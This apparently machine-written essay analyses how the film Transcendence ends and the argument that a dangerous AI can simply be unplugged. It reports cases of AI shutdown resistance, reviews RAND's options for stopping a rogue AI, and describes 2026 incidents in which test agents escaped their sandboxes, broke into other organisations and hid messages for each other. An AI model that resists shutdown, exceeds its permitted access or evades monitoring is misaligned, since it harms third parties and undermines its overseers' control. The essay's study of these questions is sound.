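# The blackout that ends the film Transcendence and the argument over unplugging AI

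## What happens at the end of Transcendence

*Transcendence* is a 2014 American science fiction thriller about a dying researcher whose wife copies his mind into a computer. The copy gets onto the internet, becomes far more intelligent than any human and alarms nearly everyone who helped make it. At the end, a computer virus destroys the copy and takes down the internet and electric power across the world. The ending bears on the unplugging argument, the claim that a dangerous AI is no great threat because people can switch it off. People in the film do get the AI switched off, but they lose most of modern life in the process.

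Wally Pfister, until then best known as Christopher Nolan's cinematographer, made his directing debut with *Transcendence*. Jack Paglen's script had appeared on the 2012 Black List, a survey of well-liked unproduced screenplays, and Pfister wrote further drafts without a credit. Johnny Depp plays the scientist Will Caster, Rebecca Hall his wife and fellow researcher Evelyn, and Paul Bettany their friend and colleague Max Waters. Morgan Freeman, Cillian Murphy and Kate Mara play the other main parts. Warner Bros. released the film in the United States on 18 April 2014, to mostly poor reviews. It opened in fourth place with $10.9 million, which Inquirer Entertainment's *Depp flops, ‘Captain America’ rules US box-office* (2014) called the worst debut of Depp's career. The Numbers' *Transcendence (2014)*, an entry in a box-office database, lists a budget of $100 million and worldwide ticket sales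 of $103 million, only $23 million of it from the United States and Canada. Other estimates of the budget run as high as $150 million. Since cinemas keep part of the ticket price, the film lost money on either figure.

### From one machine to the whole network

Early in the story, an armed group called Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT) attacks AI laboratories across the United States. One of its members shoots Will with a bullet laced with radioactive polonium, leaving him about a month to live. A colleague had already uploaded the mind of a monkey, and Evelyn decides to try the same with her husband. She and Max use processors from PINN, the AI system that Will's laboratory had built. Will dies, and some time later the uploaded copy of his mind begins to communicate.

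For a short while he runs on one machine, with two people beside the switch. Evelyn even uses it. According to PopMatters' *Johnny Depp Is Ubiquitous Not Only in Real Life, but in ‘Transcendence’, Too*, the copy comes to life after she turns the misbehaving computer off in frustration and then on again. A reviewer at MovieFail who had studied computer science made fun of a dialog box she calls up with three keystrokes, reading "System Shutdown: YES or NO?"

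Max soon wants to shut down the uploaded Will. *"Transcendence" A Movie Review* (Prisco, 2014) describes Max watching a log on a screen as Will, only just conscious, starts to re-engineer his own code. According to the plot summary at High On Films, the copy then asks for a processor three times as powerful and a connection to financial markets and educational databases. Max cuts him off, saying that this may not be Will at all, and wants the machine to stay off. Evelyn is furious and tells him to leave. There is no technical obstacle to shutting down the uploaded Will at this point, but he survives because Evelyn controls the switch and believes that he is her husband.

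RIFT then kidnaps Max outside a bar, traces Evelyn through his phone and sets off to destroy the computer. Evelyn links it to the internet by satellite before they arrive, and gets away. RIFT wrecks the equipment, but the uploaded Will has already left it. Reviewers disagree about whether this happens in a warehouse, a garage or the Casters' house. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, reviewed the film for an academic journal in *Film Review* (2014) and saw the raid as one of several RIFT actions that backfire. In his account, the break-in prompts Evelyn to hurry the uploaded Will online, where he can gain influence over the whole world. The shooting had backfired in the same way, because without it nobody would have uploaded Will.

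Once online, he makes money through a company in Evelyn's name, earning $38 million on the first day according to High On Films. The couple settle on Brightwood, a run-down desert town, where construction workers build an underground data centre powered by miles of solar panels. Two years later, the uploaded Will is a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at almost every mental task. His main achievement is nanotechnology, particles too small to see that can repair materials and living tissue. He cures sick and injured people who come to Brightwood, but the cure also connects them to him. The other characters call these people hybrids. They keep their own minds, but he can move their bodies and speak through them in his own voice. When he tries to touch Evelyn through one of them, she recoils.

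Joseph Tagger, the Casters' old mentor (Freeman), and the FBI agent Donald Buchanan (Murphy) tour the site and become convinced that Will is building an army. The government now sides with RIFT, partly so that it will have someone to blame if things go wrong. According to High On Films, Buchanan prepares to shut down the internet and cut the power to every networked hard drive on Earth. This is a far larger shutdown than the one Max had wanted two years before, which would have taken a single switch.

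Even a plan this large may come too late, because the uploaded Will has also been releasing his particles into the soil. Mind Matters' *Transcendence Review, Part 2* (2022) describes how they rise from there into the clouds and enter the water cycle, which carries them everywhere. Particles that fall as rain cannot be unplugged. Max shows Evelyn that they are copying themselves and warns her that the machine will have enclosed the whole planet by the next summer.

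### How the virus works

The weapon is a computer virus that looks for the uploaded Will's source code and destroys whatever carries it. Max needs a sample of the code to write the virus, and RIFT gets one by capturing a hybrid. The fan-compiled *Transcendence* page on TV Tropes identifies him as Martin, the first man the particles saved. His captors shoot him several times and hold him in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so that the uploaded Will cannot reach him. His body cannot heal itself without the network, and he dies.

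Getting the virus into the uploaded Will is harder. He has wanted to upload Evelyn's mind, as he once let her upload his, so she proposes that Max inject her with the virus, which Will would then take in when he uploads her. Max tries to talk her out of it because the virus will alter her cells and kill her when it takes effect. A computer virus in a bloodstream makes sense only in a story where people already have code in their bodies, and ReelViews' *Transcendence* (2014) lists the virus among the parts of the plot that do not hold together.

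Evelyn returns to Brightwood, where the uploaded Will has built himself a human body that looks like the one that died. The trick fails because he knows at once that she is carrying the virus. The FBI and RIFT, watching from a distance, lose patience and open fire with artillery, destroying much of his power supply and fatally wounding Evelyn. Bree (Mara), the leader of RIFT, then threatens to kill Max unless the uploaded Will takes the virus. Max tells her that the threat is useless, because a machine without human feeling will not care whether he lives.

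The uploaded Will does care. He explains that he has enough power left either to heal Evelyn or to upload the virus, and Evelyn tells him that Max should not die for what the two of them have done. He uploads the virus. After Evelyn acknowledges that he really is Will and he answers, "I always was," husband and wife die together.

The attack works because its target, the uploaded Will, agrees to it. Reviewers give him different motives. In the Mind Matters account he comes to see himself as a threat to humanity, while in most plot summaries he acts to save Max. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence* goes further, arguing that he must have been complicit in his own end, since he had foreseen the assault and could surely have found a way to survive it. The claim that he could have survived is a guess about what a superintelligence could do, and the shelling clearly narrowed his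 options. But it left him enough power for one act, and he could have used it to help his wife. Baum's judgement that Will is "in complete control of the outcome" is a little strong, given the artillery fire, but it fits the scene on the decisive point, because nobody else in the film has a way to make the virus take effect.

### What goes dark, and for how long

The blackout that follows is worldwide, but accounts differ on what shuts down. Prisco mentions only a "global Internet shutdown". Baum says the internet shuts down, but that the film leaves it unclear whether all other electronics do too. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says the plan shuts down the internet and all of Earth's electric power, after which people live a "preindustrial lifestyle".

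Much of the disagreement arises because the film shows so little of life after the virus. The evidence is mainly a walk through one city with a voice-over by Max, which opens the film before the story jumps back in time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Transcendence'* quotes him as saying, "They say there's power in Boston, some phone service in Denver." If that is right, some power stations run and some electronics work, so "all" is too strong, at least for the date of this scene. The first days may have been worse. His "they say" also suggests that a man in California can learn about Boston only by rumour. The scene supports a picture of a world with no internet, no electricity in most places and a few pockets of recovery.

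The film also leaves unclear how a virus aimed at one program brings down the power grid. By this stage the uploaded Will has spread through the world's networked computers, so a virus that destroys everything with his code on it would also destroy the computers that run the grid. ReelViews instead interprets the opening to mean that the internet failed first and that losing it took down the power.

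The street is in Berkeley, California, where the Casters used to live. Soldiers stand about, and broken phones and laptops lie on the ground. A shopkeeper props his door open with a computer keyboard. The Daily Free Press, the student paper at Boston University, mentions people bartering for food that will keep, and PopOptiq describes a corner shop with almost nothing left on its shelves. Max reflects that the internet was meant to make the world smaller, but that the world feels smaller without it. He wonders whether it was all inevitable, "an unavoidable collision between mankind and technology". TV Tropes infers from the scale of the loss that countless millions have died, but reviewers describe only shortage and disrepair on screen.

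This opening flash-forward was a late addition. A reviewer at the screenwriting site ScriptShadow, who had read Paglen's script before the film came out, complained that it was new and did nothing for the story. It does matter for dating the last scene, on which plot summaries disagree. *Transcendence (2014 film)*, an encyclopedia article archived in 2021, puts that scene five years after the virus, whereas High On Films and the philosopher Bert Olivier, writing in Thought Leader, put it three years after.

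The blackout has lasted about three years by the final scene. After the opening scene a caption reads "Five Years Earlier", and the story resumes before the shooting of Will. PopOptiq's reviewer noticed that the closing scene repeats footage from the opening one, so both show the same day. The five years therefore run from the days before the attacks to Max's walk through Berkeley. Subtracting the two years at Brightwood leaves three for the blackout, minus the weeks of Will's illness and any other time the plot takes up. The summary's figure of five years probably includes the time before the blackout. The film doesn't show how much longer the blackout lasts, and Baum allows that the internet may be gone for good.

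### The garden, and what Pfister meant by it

Max's walk ends in the Casters' old garden, which is overgrown and dead apart from a few sunflowers in full bloom. Years earlier, Will had put up copper mesh there as a Faraday cage, to keep phone signals from disturbing him and Evelyn. A drop of water falls from a petal into a puddle of oil, and the puddle turns clear. Max realizes that the mesh kept the virus out and that a few of the uploaded Will's particles are still active. In the closing voice-over, he says that Will made the garden "for the same reason he did everything", so that he and Evelyn could be together.

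TV Tropes contributors point out that a copper fence about two metres high and open to the sky would not keep radio signals out. Within the story, however, it is fairly clear that the virus missed the particles inside the fence. Prisco took the scene as a hint that Will and Evelyn still exist "somewhere", and the TV Tropes contributors read it the same way. Elsewhere the particles seem to have stopped working. When the virus strikes, a blind man they had cured clutches at his eyes, apparently blind again.

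The ending also changes how the uploaded Will looks. Before he dies, he tells Evelyn that he did everything for her, because she had gone into science to undo the damage people have done to nature. Flashbacks, which last less than a minute according to Mind Matters, show that the particles in the water were there to clean it. He had also held back under attack, pinning his enemies to the ground without killing any of them. ScriptShadow confirms that he was good in the original script too, so Pfister did not add the twist later. Evelyn and the others still had reason to fear him, since he had taken control of people's bodies and released self-copying machines into the world's water without asking anyone.

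Pfister discussed the ending in several interviews. "Everything he does is for her," he said in CinemaBlend's *Transcendence Director Explains The Twist Ending*, adding that Max realises this too late. He wanted viewers to be confused about which side to take, because they would want to take one. When pressed for a conclusion, he said that technology can do good or harm depending on who controls it.

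He gave a fuller answer on a conference call with student journalists, which O'Connor wrote up for *Emertainment Monthly* in *Academy Award Winning Cinematographer Wally Pfister Discusses His Directorial Debut "Transcendence"*. He denied making any statement as director and said that the film has no defined villains, RIFT included. He thought that if the filmmaker was saying anything, it was Evelyn's view that there are reasons to use technology against the environmental problems people have caused. He mentioned switching things off only once, when he said the ending is also "a little bit of a wink" at the idea of turning off one's devices every now and again to enjoy nature.

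## Does the ending answer "just unplug it"?

The science educator Bill Nye made the unplugging argument in a 2016 interview with Big Think. If people can build a computer smart enough to figure out that it needs to kill them, he said, "we can unplug it". His examples were airport trains and sewer valves, which software already runs and which stop when someone cuts the power. "We still control electricity," he said, and he thought bringing it to the two billion people who had none was more urgent. Raw Story reports that he said on the talk show StarTalk that "someone literally has to shovel the coal to keep the robots going". Fortune has since repeated the 2016 line and applied it to today's fears of AI.

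Nye talks mainly about the power supply, but more than that has to be true before anyone can conclude that a dangerous AI is no great threat. The argument needs four premises:

1. The AI depends on power and hardware that people control.
2. People would notice the danger and agree to act in time.
3. The AI could not prevent them from switching it off, or would not try.
4. Switching the AI off costs less than leaving it on.

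*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar list. People must identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop it "without creating an even greater hazard". The paper grants that these conditions can be met, and that switching off a model on known machines is often a practical and effective safeguard. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes a local shutdown, which cuts power or network access to one machine, data centre or region. "You literally unplug a cable," he says, and he thinks local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far.

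### The premises against the film

People control the uploaded Will's power and hardware only at the start. He begins on one machine, moves to a data centre with its own solar panels, and then spreads to networked computers everywhere and to particles in the rain. Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson gave Nye a similar answer on StarTalk, saying the machines will control the grid: "They're not going to wait for you to plug them in."

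The particles are fantasy, but real data centres commonly have their own power supply. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its makers and users did not intend. If it were in a known building, backup power would only delay its shutdown, because people can switch off a generator too. An AI on unidentified machines would be much harder to shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown fairly straightforward while an AI is confined to data centres, but warns that tracking down one that has spread could be "effectively impossible".

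The film more seriously undermines the premise that people would notice and agree in time. Max notices within minutes, but nobody with the power to act agrees with him. Shortly before, he and Evelyn had decided to wipe the hard drives because the upload seemed to have failed, a scene that Flick Filosopher's *Transcendence review* (2014) mocks. Once the copy speaks, Evelyn has a reason to keep it. Later warnings also fail. Baum recalls that RIFT posts a video of a man whom the uploaded Will has made able to lift 800 pounds, expecting outrage, but the video attracts new volunteers for the treatment. By the time the government agrees, two years later, a local shutdown is no longer enough.

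Evelyn's motive is love, but data centre owners may have other reasons to delay a shutdown. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt operations and weaken a company's competitive position. In the same article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says people may have to decide before they have all the information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a false alarm could be expensive, but that if people press the switch too late, "humanity loses". Governments could not easily overrule a reluctant owner. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power at short notice, and that the realistic route is through the courts.

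The blackout is the film's answer to the premise that switching off is the less harmful choice. Nye's trains and sewer valves can stop without taking anything else down, but the uploaded Will shares his computers with everything else, so they go down with him. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper with a passage headed "Why can't we just unplug it?", raises the same possibility outside science fiction. It argues that if an AI is built into power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down may not be possible without disrupting civilization. The AI would not need to spread itself, because people would have installed it in those systems.

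The ending works best as a reply to Nye if it is read as a modest claim that people could be able to switch an AI off and still have good reason not to. In that situation, being able to unplug it would not be much comfort.

### Who makes this reply

Very few people seem to have made this reply in print using *Transcendence* as the example. Baum's review comes closest. He asks whether the shutdown was worth the blackout, but he does not address the claim that people can just unplug an AI. A writer for Mother Jones (2014) phoned the Pentagon to ask whether it had a plan for the film's scenario. A spokesman said it did not and called the scenario "completely unrealistic", adding, "at least not for now." They did not discuss the harm a shutdown would cause.

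Writers who discuss AI off switches usually choose films other than *Transcendence*. In *Where is your AI off switch now?*, Saunders uses *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a defence computer takes control, to argue that people will hand over power to AI by coming to depend on it. Nye also mentioned *Colossus* and *Ex Machina*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell discussed *Transcendence* on the radio for Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), but three years later, in a talk on switching machines off, he used *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

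The best-known argument that AI could be hard to unplug comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. When asked about pulling the plug in an Oxford University Press interview that year, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he said that even systems with no will of their own and no ability to plan can be hard to switch off. "Where is the off-switch to the entire Internet?" he asked. In a 2015 TED talk, he said that a shutdown is not so easy once people have come to rely on the system. The film's blackout illustrates the same difficulty, but Bostrom does not cite *Transcendence* in the interview or the talk, so his argument is not evidence for the film's version.

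His second answer, about intelligence, is a reply to the third premise, that the AI could not prevent the shutdown. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch off humanity, he said in the talk, but they failed because humans can foresee threats and plan around them. A superintelligence would be better at this. In the 2014 interview, he doubted that the other great apes would fare much better against humans even if every person had an off switch on their neck. The comparison is weak in one respect, because people build AI systems and supply their power. People therefore start with advantages that the apes never had over humans, though they may lose them once an AI has spread.

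According to IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom said in the talk that superhuman AI will be impossible to switch off. He actually concluded only that "we should not be confident that we have this under control", but that is enough to answer Nye, who is confident that we do.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, thought Bostrom had left out something more important. *Bostrom should modify his standard reply* accepts what he says but adds that even a perfect method of containing AI would not remove the danger, because someone else, such as a terrorist, could build an unsafe AI and release it on purpose. Another user replied that this is only a further reason to work on AI with good values. One could also argue the reverse, that boxing in a superintelligence would be extremely unsafe even if only one team could build it. The first commenter agreed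 that there are several reasons and said the point was meant as an addition. It does bear on the unplugging argument, since people can unplug an AI only if whoever runs it wants it off or can be forced to give it up. In the film, Evelyn puts the uploaded Will online herself.

### Why a machine might resist

Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, explains how a machine could resist shutdown without any instinct for survival. A robot told to fetch the coffee works out that it could fail if somebody switches it off, so disabling its own off switch helps it succeed. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning applies to nearly any fixed goal.

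Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. It then reasons that a person would switch it off only if it were doing something wrong, and since it does not want to do wrong, it should allow the shutdown. Russell says the machine's incentive to allow this depends directly on how uncertain it is, and that people are provably better off with such a machine than without it. The uploaded Will behaves a little like this when he accepts the virus, but nobody designed him to give way.

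In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that arguments like the coffee example need further assumptions. Staying on may help an AI achieve one goal, but it may have several, and respect for human wishes could outweigh the rest. A catastrophe would also interfere with many of the goals an AI might have. Showing that a machine would resist shutdown when human survival is at stake therefore requires assumptions about what it wants and how much. In tests run in 2025 and 2026, some leading models evaded shutdown to finish a task, but clearer instructions mostly or entirely stopped this. Thorstad notes that the most thorough study involved no task that could do serious harm.

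### Baum on whether the shutdown was right

Baum considers a different question from Nye's: supposing that people can switch the uploaded Will off, should they? He lists seven factors:

1. Civilization probably needs the internet and other electronics to build a desirable AI, colonize space and achieve other things of very high value.
2. Without them, humanity can stay on Earth for about a billion years at most.
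3. With them, it can colonize space and last many orders of magnitude longer.
4. The uploaded Will was himself an AI, and was moving towards colonizing space and other outcomes of high value.
5. Nobody knows whether he was sentient, but he appears both sentient and happy.
6. He changes the world in ways most people would call good, making people healthier, stronger and at least as happy, and cleaning up the environment.
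7. Nobody knows whether he would have continued like this, but his record makes it more likely than not.

His verdict depends on whether the loss is permanent. If the internet and other electronics never come back, the characters were wrong to destroy the uploaded Will, because they gave up an enormous future in exchange for a billion years at best. If the loss is temporary, they were right, because humanity gains time to think about AI more carefully and, having lived through one takeover, would probably make a better decision about the next launch.

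Some of the factors are too favorable to the uploaded Will. The sixth omits his ability to take over the bodies of the people he heals. The seventh is based on the assumption that his two years of good works would continue into the distant future, but a superintelligence that wanted power might well begin by making itself useful.

A more serious gap is that none of the seven counts the people the blackout kills. TV Tropes contributors guess at "millions if not billions". Baum could answer that even billions of deaths are small beside a future many times longer than a billion years, but most people would not accept that as a reason to leave them out. The deaths also matter on his own terms, because a world that has lost that many people is less likely to recover, and his verdict depends on recovery.

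The film suggests that the loss is temporary, at least for electricity, since Boston has power about three years later. Max and the others could not have known that when they made the virus, so they had to act on a probability. A small calculation shows how much depends on that probability.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that don't come from Baum, that a world that never regains its electronics is worth 0, a world run by the uploaded Will is worth 40, and a world that recovers from the blackout is worth 100. If *p* is the chance that the loss is permanent, destroying Will is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is better than leaving him on as long as *p* is below 60%.

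The blackout also causes deaths and hardship, whether or not the world recovers. If that harm counts as 20, destroying him is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 20, which is more than the 40 for a world under him only if *p* is below 40%. If the harm is 60 or more, destroying him is never the better choice, even if recovery is certain. If we trust the uploaded Will less and value a world under him at only 10, with the harm still at 20, the limit on *p* rises to 70%. Baum's two verdicts correspond to *p* at 100% and at 0%.

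### Objections to using the film this way

Defenders of the unplugging argument can say that the characters simply waited too long. On the first day, Max could have ended the danger with one switch, without disrupting anyone's services. That is true, and it is a good reason to prepare for local shutdowns. But Max had only a suspicion that day, and the AI seemed to Evelyn to be her husband. By the time the evidence convinced the government, it was too late to stop the AI without widespread disruption. An early shutdown causes little disruption partly because the AI has not done much yet, but that also makes it hard to persuade anyone that a shutdown is necessary. The objection therefore succeeds only if people are willing to switch off systems on suspicion and accept that some of them will turn out to have been harmless.

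A second, opposite objection is that the uploaded Will lets himself be killed, so the film does not show that even a worldwide blackout would stop an AI that wanted to survive. Baum himself makes this point. He adds that the uploaded Will is weaker than the AIs many commentators expect, and that people may never get the chance to end a real one. Anyone who cites the film to argue that unplugging an AI is possible but would do great harm has to accept this objection, because the film supports only the claim about harm. Even that claim is less secure than it looks. Since Will was willing to die, he might have withdrawn from the world's computers first and left them working, although the artillery had left him little power to do so.

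The third objection is that a scripted outcome is not evidence, since Pfister and Paglen could have written an ending in which the lights stayed on. Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias" in the 2014 interview. Novels and films, he said, present only entertaining scenarios, which may have little in common with the probable ones. His example was a small team that defeats an apparently invincible machine with one fatal flaw, "probably related to some sort of emotional hang-up". He did not name *Transcendence*, but the description fits it closely.

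Although it is fiction, the film can show someone who says "just unplug it" that doing so could cause harm they hadn't considered. But they can't learn from it how great that harm would be, and the film is least believable where they would need it to be accurate, in how the virus takes down the power grid.

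## What a real global shutdown would cost and whether it would work

In 2014, Pentagon spokesman Lieutenant Colonel Damien Pickart told Mother Jones that the Pentagon had no plan for the film's scenario. He added that nobody there was going to talk about it because the people working on cyber warfare had "serious stuff" to deal with. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do in a similar scenario, where an AI has spread around the world and must be stopped almost regardless of the consequences. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer says people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solve.

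The paper deals only with an extreme case, in which an AI has spread across the world's computers or soon will, threatens people on a vast scale, and can keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach, and he examines three: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent against the rogue one. He leaves out cutting the power to a data centre because its effect is local, although he thinks such measures are probably critical to any overall strategy.

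### Three ways to stop an AI that has spread

The electromagnetic pulse is meant to destroy the electronics the AI runs on, but Vermeer doubts it would do so reliably. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, large data centres may be better shielded than most buildings, and nobody can find out how much equipment would fail without setting off a real pulse. The power grid is more exposed, so the pulse might cut off the AI's electricity, but it would cut off everyone else's too.

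Each explosion would also have a strong effect over only a small area. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. The detonations would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war, and they might respond with their own weapons.

Even if no one retaliated, the pulse would work only if it harmed the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back. An AI that had shielded robots, or could restore itself from backups, might recover while people were still without power, computers and telephones. Baum's verdict on the film's blackout depends on whether humanity recovers, but in a real attack it would also matter whether the AI recovered first.

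A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. It would leave the hardware intact but still severely harm people, because finance, traffic control, public safety, the armed forces and the control systems of power and water plants rely on the internet.

In 2014, Bostrom asked where the off-switch to the entire internet was. As far as Vermeer can tell, there isn't one. More than 600 submarine cables are in service or planned, and the Internet Society counts over 1,500 active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. Disconnecting all the cables and exchange points would take thousands of people and near-unanimous agreement between countries, and traffic could still travel by satellite and over private lines. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available.

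Interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic might be more feasible, at least for a while. But some of these systems exist mainly for human convenience, and a capable AI could probably manage without them. A shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organise that work without the internet.

The third option is to fight the AI with other AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds. Programs he calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would probably damage infrastructure less than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and he thinks this option is more likely to work.

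Fighting a rogue AI with other software is also the most speculative option. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target to win, and people might then lose control of it too. Building an off switch into the digital vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The defenders would have one advantage, because they could give their AI whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

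The virus in *Transcendence* most resembles the hunter/killer AI, because it seeks out one program and destroys it, but its side effects are closer to those of the other two options. The film's shutdown works almost completely, leaving only a few particles in a garden. Vermeer doesn't expect a real shutdown to be as thorough. He suggests using the options in layers, with the pulse as a last resort, but warns that even this might not be enough.

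His analysis also counts against the worldwide shutdown the FBI plans in the film. Cutting the world's power would have hurt the uploaded Will, who had his own solar plant, less than almost everyone else.

### What blackouts cost

Vermeer expects "massive economic harm" from an unprepared internet shutdown but doesn't estimate its size. Smaller blackouts give some idea of the scale. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday. Grid operators had restored almost all power by the next morning, with help from the French and Moroccan grids. CEOE, Spain's main employers' federation, estimated the country's loss at €1.6 billion, about 0.1% of a year's output, or a little over a third of a day's.

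*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, estimates the cost of a much worse event. In its scenario, malicious software damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. Some get it back within a day, while others wait weeks. The American economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

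If each day of the film's roughly three-year blackout cost the world the same share of daily output that the 2025 blackout cost Spain, the total would be slightly more than a year of world output, or well over $100 trillion.

This is a rough calculation, and the real loss would probably be much larger. Spanish shops had stock, hospitals had fuel for their generators, and people could make up some of the missed work later in the week. After three months without power, the stock and the fuel would be gone. If every grid had failed, no country could rely on a neighbour to help restart its own. The figure also leaves out deaths, which would matter far more than lost output in a blackout of that length.

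### What officials wanted in a rehearsed crisis

These harms are a strong reason to prefer a local shutdown wherever possible. Vermeer himself thinks that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse if people know where the AI is running.

People who rehearsed such a crisis came to a similar view. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran that year. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts, played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis.

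At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

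In all four exercises, the players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown of the machines at risk, or that one was feasible at all. They wanted to know which systems were most dangerous and how to switch off only those. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an AI that had taken over a machine's software might disable a software switch. The players also wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. Their ideas for attacking the AI directly ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

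The players also found it hard to decide whom to act against. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to stop it from spreading. They could not easily prepare for both. The characters in *Transcendence* never face this problem, because they know from the start which machine they are fighting.

Players in two of the exercises disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought this might be necessary, but others objected that it could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

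The exercises recorded what informed people wanted after two hours with an invented crisis, but they didn't test which measures would have worked. Vermeer also co-wrote the paper by Smith and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent support for his own. But the players' preference for targeted shutdowns makes sense given how little a global one could be expected to achieve.

Targeted shutdowns depend on finding the AI early. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The paper also finds that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

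### How companies stopped real agents in 2026

In 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. The more serious case happened at OpenAI in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking a hacking test gained internet access they were not supposed to have. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to pass the test.

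OpenAI's first attempt to deal with the agents failed. Early in July the agents overloaded an internal server, and the security team closed one known weakness and rebuilt the server. The people leading the response did not realise that agents had been using it to leave each other messages, although another team had noticed some of this activity in late May. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

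Local measures eventually stopped them. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's staff, working with their own AI agents, detected the intrusion and ended it on their systems. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. The company then deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, restricted access to it, and delayed some of its most advanced training. Because OpenAI was running the agents itself, it could stop them without shutting down anyone else's services. In a separate case, OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

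The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic noticed none of them until July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it found the first signs, which was too late to interrupt the attacks.

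One of the models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Another uploaded malicious software to a public software library. The library's automated security removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The oldest of the three models continued in all four runs after identifying that it had reached a real system.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident. SecurityWeek reports that a Claude model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it from quitting. The model then went online and got into another organisation's system.

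Some experts object to calling such agents rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward, who says of OpenAI's agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He is right that the agent did not rebel, but nobody at OpenAI had asked it to break into another company, so it still fits the definition of a rogue AI that Vermeer uses, which requires no malice. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European regulators could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents as early as December.

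These incidents were far less serious than the one in Vermeer's paper. They give the unplugging argument some support, since OpenAI did switch its agents off. Noticing what the agents were doing was harder. OpenAI has calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company was not monitoring those tests this way.

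OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts. Staff no longer need proof of danger before they pause the activity, and are now expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

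## How critics and AI researchers judge the film's picture of AI

Most critics disliked *Transcendence*, but many of their complaints, such as Johnny Depp's sleepy performance, have nothing to do with whether its AI is believable. On Rotten Tomatoes, 19% of 228 critics' reviews are favorable, and the average rating is 4.6 out of 10. The average score on Metacritic is 42 out of 100. The averages are a better guide to how much critics disliked the film, since the percentage counts a mildly negative review the same as a harsh one.

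A few critics loved the film. Richard Roeper of the *Chicago Sun-Times* gave it an A and called it "the best kind of science fiction", though his praise for the story doesn't show that it is plausible. Prisco also thought the film was much better than the average science fiction film and was surprised by the bad press.

### What critics thought of the AI

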